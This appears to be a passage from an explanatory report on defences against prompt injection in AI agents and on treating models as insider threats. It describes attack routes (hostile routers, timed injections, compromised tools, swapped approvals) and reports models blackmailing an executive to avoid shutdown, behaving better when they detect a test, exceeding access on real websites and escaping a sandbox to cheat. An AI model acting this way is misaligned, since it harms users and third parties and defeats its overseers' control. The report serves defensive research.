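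ROPE normally refuses in the last case. In one test without an attack, the user asked an agent to fetch an electricity bill from a website and pay it. The payee's account number appeared only in the bill, so ROPE blocked the payment, just as it would have blocked one to a forged account. COBRA would ask the user for a missing value before starting. That makes P small again, but the user then has to find the account number, which may be the work they wanted to delegate.

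### What an attacker can still do with a full view

Even when the payee is safe, many permitted actions have parts that no rule covers. Ma and colleagues examined all 51 fixed attacks that succeeded against ROPE across two benchmarks. In 21, the agent sent harmful content to a permitted destination. For example, one user asked the agent to send Alice a summary of an article, and the agent also sent her a phishing link from the article. In 23, the agent promoted the attacker's hotel in its reply to the user, which involved no tool call. In the other seven, the user had let content that the attacker could write determine a sensitive value. None of these attacks broke ROPE's guarantees, because no origin rule covered the harmful part.

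An attacker who reads the session can see which link Alice expects and write something similar. They can also wait for a loosely worded request. Ma and colleagues found with AutoDojo that attacks usually succeed more often on such requests.

When permissions change during a session, an attack's success can depend on timing. In one of Dongol's examples, an agent reads an untrusted email, then reads a secret, and then gives up its permission to send messages. A planted instruction can take effect after the agent reads the secret but before it gives up that permission. An attacker who watches the session can see when that opportunity arises, while an attacker who can't see the session has to hope the instruction takes effect in time.

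Dongol proves that a monitor can close this gap. When the agent first reads untrusted content, the monitor permanently withdraws every tool that an injection could call. The agent then leaks no more than it would have without the injection, whatever the model treats as an instruction. The proof assumes that each injection causes only one call and that neither secrets nor the monitor's responses affect when the model obeys an injection. The defence also blocks legitimate work, since an agent that loses its sending tool can't answer the email it has just read.

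The agent's visible behaviour can also reveal information. In another of Dongol's examples, the user approves an exact reply, but an injection instructs the agent to send a private value first. The monitor allows that message only if the value is identical to the approved reply. The recipient sees the same text either way, but it arrives one step earlier if the two match, so its timing reveals whether they match.

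Progent reveals more by default because it sends the agent an explanation when it blocks a call. If a router reads that explanation, the risk is the same as with ARGUS's hints.

### When the attacker controls the path or the runtime

These guarantees need trusted software between the model and its tools. ROPE assumes that the attacker can't alter the request and that no tool is malicious, and Progent assumes that the attacker can't change the agent's model or system prompt. A router can break such assumptions. CaMeL's program arrives as a model's reply, so a router can change it before the interpreter runs it, as Luo and colleagues did.

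Progent and ROPE have a similar weakness if calls to the models that write their rules go through the same router. The router could replace the rules, and the checking program would then enforce the attacker's version. An attacker who controls the runtime itself can skip the check.

Fixed rules limit what a router can do. ROPE can discard any task-specific rule that is looser than its default. A router shouldn't be able to redirect the money if the default requires the payee to appear in the request, the check reads the request on the user's own machine, and the software contacts the bank directly.

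Ma and colleagues tested this option with cheaper models writing the rules, but not with a hostile router. The option cut the attack success rate from 1.6–5.8% to zero, but it also reduced utility without an attack from 20.0–23.3% to 15.0–18.3%.

A defence can add another party that can read the agent's full context. In Progent's proxy mode, users send the agent's model and tool traffic through Progent's own server, which becomes another router they have to trust. The server also can't check tools built into the agent.

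A compromised tool can also defeat a check on its arguments. For example, a malicious payment tool could receive the number NP-4471, which passes the check, and pay X-9902 instead. COBRA requires new approval when a tool's description changes, but the code on the tool's server can change without changing the description.

### Approving one action and running another

Requiring a person's approval can restrict the agent further, since the payment must then satisfy both the rules and the person. This works only if the software runs exactly what the person approved. *Loopjacking* (Kumar, 2026) describes two ways this can fail. The approval screen can leave out part of the action, or someone can change the pending action after the person approves it.

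Kumar reproduced such failures in three of four products:

- **Agno AgentOS:** an administrator approved a mock transfer of 20 units to a vendor. A user without approval rights then changed it to 2,000 units for another recipient, and the software made that transfer. This happened in seven tested releases.
- **LangGraph Agent Server:** the same kind of substitution worked in 12 releases, but only with permissions that let the other user edit the pending action.
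- **OpenClaw:** one version showed only part of a command for approval and ran all of it. The next version rejected the mismatch.
- **OpenAI Agents SDK:** the two tested versions rejected the changed action.

Kumar chose these products to compare different mechanisms, so the results don't show how common the problem is. A script gave each approval after checking what the product displayed, so the failures came from the software and not from a careless reader.

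A co-resident agent that can read and edit a shared task may see what a person has approved and replace it before it runs. A system can prevent this by showing the person the complete action, storing that action with the approval, and comparing it with the pending action immediately before execution. The payment tag in the previous section does this for the payee and amount.

### The cost in completed tasks

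Restrictive rules also block legitimate work. Ma and colleagues compared several defences on AgentDyn's 60 open-ended tasks, using GPT-4o-mini as the agent and no attacks.

| Defence | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| None | 46.7% |
| ROPE | 36.7% |
| DRIFT | 18.3% |
| PFI, which hides untrusted content from the planner | 15.0% |
| Progent | 6.7% |
| CaMeL | 0.0% |

ROPE's designers reported these results themselves, and their figure for ROPE is lower than the 43.3% in the AutoDojo study. CaMeL's zero is partly due to its design. As *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) explains, a planner that can't read untrusted content can't write the plan when that content contains the required steps.

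*AgentVisor* (Ying, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has a second language model, the auditor, decide whether to allow a tool call. The auditor can judge cases that fixed rules would block. It receives no raw outside content, but it does receive the developer's instructions, the user's request, the proposed call, and a cleaned history of earlier calls with short summaries of their results. It checks whether the tool suits the agent's role, whether the call serves the user's goal, and whether the arguments match what the user specified. If the call fails a check, the agent receives an explanation and gets one chance to correct it.

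With GPT-4o on AgentDojo, AgentVisor reduced the success rate of the benchmark's usual attack from 45.1% to 0.7%. Utility without an attack stayed at 85%. Utility under attack was 66.7% with the correction step and 13.3% when AgentVisor only blocked calls. Tasks without an attack took about 41% longer.

However, the attacks were mostly static, and AgentVisor runs the corrected call without auditing it again. The agent writes that call without access to the raw outside content, but the summaries could still contain a false claim. An auditor without access to the bill is also unlikely to detect that it is forged.

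In *Blocking at the Boundary*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2026) let the auditor read the recorded history of long tasks, including the attacker's text. In one of their attacks, an agent was processing refunds when a tool response included a false claim that an earlier refund had never arrived. The agent confirmed that the order, amount and payee matched genuine records, then issued another refund of $3,612.59. A rule that checked only where those values came from might have allowed the refund, since only the reason for it was false.

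The auditor Path-Aligned Attribution breaks a pending action into parts, such as the recipient and amount. For each part, it looks for the source of the value and of the decision to use it. It blocks the action if text that an attacker could have written meets two conditions. The text must have had a significant effect that the user's task doesn't justify, and it must either have steered the decision or conflict with other evidence. Ordinary code checks that the passages the auditor cites exist, and a language model judges what they mean.

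Liu and colleagues tested the defence on recorded runs of Claude Code and Codex, with 479 successful attacks and matching clean runs. Using Claude Sonnet 5, the defence caught 86% of the actions that advanced an attack. It wrongly blocked 6.0% of other actions for Claude Code and 7.7% for Codex. ARGUS caught 44% to 47% of the actions that advanced an attack and wrongly blocked 16% to 33% of other actions.

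Those error rates add up over a task. Clean runs contained about 2.6 auditable actions for Claude Code and 3.7 for Codex. If the same rates applied to clean runs and errors were independent, about 15% of Claude Code's clean runs and 25% of Codex's would have at least one action wrongly blocked.

The attackers in this test had studied a complete earlier run of the same task, but they fixed their payloads in advance and couldn't watch the run under attack. Liu and colleagues also excluded attacks aimed at the auditor. An attacker inside a live session could see which claims the agent had checked and plant supporting evidence before the next action, and the auditor would read that evidence too.

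## Insider-threat reasoning applied to agents and models

Employers faced attackers with legitimate access long before AI agents existed. A payments clerk can see which bills are due, who approves them and how closely anyone checks them. An attacker who reads an agent's live session can see similar details, so the methods that limit the damage a clerk can do may also work for agents. Some security specialists and AI developers now apply the same reasoning to the model itself.

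### What an insider has

*Insider Threat Mitigation*, from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), defines an insider as any person who has or had authorised access to an organisation's resources, or knowledge of them. An insider threat is the potential for that person to use the access or knowledge to cause harm. The person doesn't have to intend the harm, since CISA's *Defining Insider Threats* covers people who act "wittingly or unwittingly".

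Security teams usually distinguish three kinds of insider:

- A **malicious** insider causes harm on purpose, for example by stealing designs or committing fraud.
- A **negligent** insider causes harm through carelessness or an honest mistake. The research overview *Malicious Insider Threats* separates the two because better training may prevent mistakes, while carelessness may call for more engaged workers.
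- A **compromised** insider has lost control of an account to an outsider, or serves an outsider's purposes without realising it.

CISA's list of malicious, complacent and unintentional acts has no separate category for compromised insiders. But according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New CISA Guidance Targets Insider Threat Risks*, the agency warns that negligence and error can give outside attackers an opening.

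CISA's *Insider Threats 101* (2024) describes insiders' advantages as authorised access and a "special understanding" of the organisation, which can include its routines and safeguards. These advantages let insiders choose when to act, such as on a busy afternoon when the usual approver is away. They also let insiders hide a harmful act among ordinary work, because a clerk who pays bills all day attracts little attention by paying one more.

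CISA's definition refers to people. In SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar*, Rex Booth, security chief of the software company SailPoint, argues that it should also cover AI agents and machine accounts. CISA's guide doesn't explicitly extend the definition to them, although its latest update added material on AI, according to Security Today's *CISA Expands Insider Threat Guidance* (2026). Booth adds that when someone or something uses legitimate credentials, it is very hard to tell malice from a mistake.

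### An outsider in the session, or the model itself

Insider-threat reasoning applies to agents in two ways. In the first, an outside attacker gains an insider's view through a tool, a router or another agent. The attacker can then time an attack and disguise it as normal work, as an insider could. One router waited for Rust and Go projects before acting, and a second payment for the same amount as the real bill can pass as routine. The agent is like a compromised employee. It has real credentials and no harmful aim of its own, but it acts for the wrong person. Computer scientists call such a program a confused deputy.

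In the other use, the model is the possible insider. AI control research starts from this possibility and looks for safeguards that would prevent serious harm even if a model worked against its operators. Planning for this doesn't require believing that the model is hostile, just as a bank can require two signatures without suspecting its staff. Anthropic (2025) drew a similar boundary in a risk report on its own models. The report covered harm caused largely by a model's actions, which the company calls sabotage, and excluded cases in which people's intentional actions play the central role.

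An agent may call the payment tool with the wrong account number because a forged notice misled the model or because the model chose that account unprompted. A user who loses money may be unable to tell which happened. A check outside the model can block the payment in either case, without identifying the cause, if it allows payments only to the payee that the user named.

Other defences depend on the model's cooperation. Markers around outside content can't restrain a model that ignores them on purpose. CaMeL keeps untrusted text away from the model that writes the plan, but a disloyal planner could write the harmful step itself, and only a policy on the finished plan would catch it. MELON looks for tool calls that recur when the user's request is removed, so it would miss a harmful call that the model makes only while doing the user's task. A signature on a disloyal model's reply would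 still be valid. These conclusions are drawn from the defences' designs, because their tests used planted text and not disloyal models.

The table shows where the two uses part.

| | Outsider with an insider's view | Model as the insider |
|---|---|---|
| Motive | Usually money, data or further access | Perhaps none: an error, excessive zeal for the task, or an unintended goal from training |
| Deterrence | Prosecution, if anyone can find the attacker | Retraining or replacement, with unknown effect |
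| Identity | Acts through the account of a tool, router or agent | Often acts through the user's own account |
| Copying | One hostile tool can reach many sessions | The same model runs in many sessions at once |
| Memory | Can keep records of every session | Normally starts each session afresh, unless it can store notes |

Copying makes a model's faults more dangerous than an employee's, because one fault can appear in thousands of sessions on the same day. It also lets the operator put copies of the model through the same situation a thousand times and count how often they misbehave, which no employer can do with an employee.

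A human insider such as a clerk learns an office's habits over years, but a model without stored notes has only the information in its context. The operator of a router or a popular tool can study many sessions over months, and in this respect is more like a long-serving employee than the model is.

### Blackmail in a simulated company

The best-known evidence about models as insiders comes from *Agentic Misalignment*, which Lynch, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic published in June 2025. They tested 16 models from several developers as agents in fictional companies. In one scenario, the model managed a company's email, which showed that an executive planned to shut the model down that afternoon and was having an affair. The researchers counted how often the model threatened to expose the affair to prevent the shutdown.

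Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. The 96% is a share of repeated runs of this one scenario, although The Jerusalem Post describes it as a share of tested scenarios. The newspaper also reports that such behaviour was most likely when the model faced replacement or a conflict over its goals, and that models frequently disobeyed explicit instructions.

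In these tests, the model had authorised access to the mailbox and found its leverage in context that its job required it to read, without an outsider planting anything. The result is also evidence against relying on deterrence, because the threat of replacement was one of the conditions that prompted the misconduct.

The contrived scenario placed the secret close to the threat and left the model few other ways to act, so the model may have continued the story as such stories usually go. The researchers acknowledged this and knew of no such case in real use. In a further test, they asked Claude Opus 4 to consider first whether it was being evaluated. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs in which it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it concluded that it was a test. This suggests that a model may behave better when it recognises a test, although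 what it writes about its situation is an imperfect guide to what drives its behaviour.

The same problem complicates the results for later models. Willison quotes Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 4.5, which withheld full results from a similar set of scenarios because the model had often remarked that it was being tested. Anthropic did not trust the results to show how the model would behave in real situations of that kind.

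Anthropic now traces the blackmail to internet text that portrays AI as evil and bent on self-preservation. According to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, the company says it has fully removed the behaviour from newer models. The improvement on the original tests is real progress, but the tests are well known, and a model that recognises them may score well without being more trustworthy in other situations.

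In summer 2026, Anthropic published new case studies of agents altering records, hiding a code change, mislabelling a transcript and coaching a person acting as a proxy. These acts resemble workplace misconduct more than blackmail does. Unlike a blackmail message, which its target will recognize, an altered record can pass for ordinary work.

### Unintended actions on real websites

Events outside simulations look more like negligence. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) covers four kinds of action that Claude models took on real systems:

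- running commands on a server by exploiting a basic software flaw;
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website;
- working around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee;
- using link-shortening services to get around limits in Claude's own tool for fetching web pages.

Some of the websites belonged to federal, state or local agencies. *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) adds that the server belonged to a university, and that the form was a police department's tip page, which the model filled in with an invented tip. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal, notified the agencies and briefed the White House.

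Anthropic found most of these cases in a transcript review that began in July 2026. As Rijo points out, it gives neither the number of incidents nor the number of transcripts it reviewed, so outsiders cannot calculate how often this happens. The review was still under way when the report appeared.

Anthropic regards these actions as much less severe than incidents it disclosed in July and September, in which models in cybersecurity exercises took offensive actions against real systems. Anthropic found that in those incidents the models never departed from the exercise and never tried to hide evidence or coordinate with other agents. In some cases they tried to stop. But when the researchers edited a transcript to make it clearer that the setting was not a simulation, Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions while acknowledging a greater chance of real harm.

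This looks like the behavior of a reckless employee who wants to finish the job. The distinction between recklessness and malice helps predict what a model will do next, but it matters less to the server's owner. It also depends on the developer's own interpretation of the model's transcripts.

Hürriyet Daily News' *Microsoft publishes AI code of conduct* (2026) reports a more serious case, in which two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment in July 2026, reached the internet and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing code, to cheat on a cybersecurity evaluation. The apparent aim was again to do well on the assigned task, though this time by cheating.

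### Microsoft's code and Nadella's controls

Microsoft has responded to such risks with rules for how its models should behave and an argument for controls that work even if the models break those rules. It published a 37-page draft code of conduct for its models on September 14, 2026. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) reports that the code is meant to guide development from 2027. In an interview for Reuters' *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026), Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI division, presented it as a constitution of sorts for future models.

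The Journal reported that month that the draft ranks human control above finishing a task. Models must accept shutdown and must fail a task rather than work around the rules. That last requirement describes what Claude should have done in most of Anthropic's October cases. But a model follows a written rule only if it is trained to, and Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training.

On October 10, the day after Anthropic's report, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argued for outside controls in *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* (Nadella, 2026). He points out that engineers can trace the behaviour of traditional software to a particular piece of code but can't do the same for a model, yet companies give models sensitive data and let them take important actions. He argues that any capable actor with access to important systems can make mistakes or come under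 someone else's control, and that the system around it has to allow for both. He doesn't assume that models are malicious.

Nadella concludes that companies should "separate the supply of intelligence from the authority over it". The provider supplies the model, while the company using it decides what the model may access and do, and enforces those decisions outside the model. This extends a security principle from the 1970s that a program must not be able to bypass or alter whatever enforces its permissions. Nadella also wants tamper-proof records of every meaningful action, several different models for important work, audits independent of the model, and a way for an authorised person to stop a model mid-task.

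He accepts that models can usefully check one another, but warns that the result may be one opaque model watching another inside an opaque system. He also insists that a model's written reasoning should be readable, but says it is not dependable evidence because nobody yet knows how to make it consistently faithful.

Nadella's argument covers both uses of the insider idea because he treats a mistaken model and a compromised one alike. He gives no measurements, and Microsoft sells the kind of identity and security products he recommends. *Treat your AI models as insider risk* (Neely, 2026) reports that he repeated the case to a bank's audience in Sydney in November, asking for every agent to have its own identity, permissions and audit trail. Separate identities would let an investigator tell an agent's payment from its user's, but they wouldn't reveal whether the model, its instructions or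 a hostile tool caused the payment.

### Workplace measures that carry over

Least privilege means giving people only the access their job requires. Neely gives the example of a brilliant analyst who still has no signing rights on the treasury account. Of the workplace measures, least privilege has the best experimental support for agents, including Progent's test with a human approver. It is harder to apply to agents than to clerks, whose duties change slowly. An agent's duties can change with each request, so a person or a system has to write new permissions each time.

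Separation of duties requires different people to propose and approve a sensitive action. Its value depends on how independent they are. Suppose two checkers each miss a share m of harmful actions, and let ρ be the correlation between their misses. The chance that both miss the same action is

m² + ρm(1 − m).

If two checkers each miss 10% of cases and their errors are independent, they both miss the same case 1% of the time. With a correlation of 0.5, this rises to 5.5%, and with a correlation of 1 the second checker adds nothing. Two copies of one model are likely to make similar mistakes, which supports Nadella's advice to use different models.

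An agent and its auditor can both accept the same forged bill, even if they run on different models. An attacker who controls the tool that fetches bills can give both of them a false account number. The auditor and any person who approves the payment therefore need a source of evidence other than that tool, such as the bank's record of past payees.

Logging is easy to apply to agents, and Anthropic's review shows its value. Because the company had kept the transcripts, it could find actions that nobody had noticed at the time. But a complete log also contains the full context of every session, so anyone who can read it can see much of what a context-reading attacker wants to see. A company that records everything therefore has to guard the records as closely as the agent.

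Stopping a task helps only if it happens in time. A payment can go through in a second, long before a person reads an alert. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that blocks a suspicious tool call before it runs, then ends the task and alerts a human. The classifier monitors for models that aggressively probe or escape a test environment, or that unexpectedly gain internet access.

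Anthropic has also built new tooling in response to the October cases, and Rijo says the tooling blocked every case in the report. Those cases were already known, so this resembles testing a defence against a fixed attack. Anthropic seems to agree that this test isn't enough, because it switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that the tooling works reliably. An attacker in the session could also trigger tooling like this deliberately to stop the agent from working.

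### Measures with less support

Employers also rely on vetting, training, deterrence and watching for signs of trouble. For a model, the equivalent of vetting is testing before release, which can cover far more situations than an interview but is less useful if the model recognises the test. Training can change a model's behaviour more directly than a course changes an employee's, and Anthropic's results on the blackmail scenarios suggest that it can work on a known problem. It is much less clear how far the improvement extends to situations nobody anticipated.

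Deterrence has the weakest basis when applied to models. A clerk who commits fraud risks prison, and so does the criminal behind a hostile tool, if the police can find them. Developers can retrain or withdraw a model, but there is no good evidence that this prospect makes it behave better. Better engagement, the remedy for careless staff, also has no obvious equivalent for models.

Suspicious behavior is also harder to spot in an agent than in an employee. Security teams look for employees who work at odd hours or open unfamiliar files, but an agent may do both as part of its normal work. Liu and colleagues' screen for suspicious tool calls raised false alarms and still missed many of the subtler attacks. An attacker who can read the session can evade such a screen more easily, because they can see what the agent normally does and imitate it.
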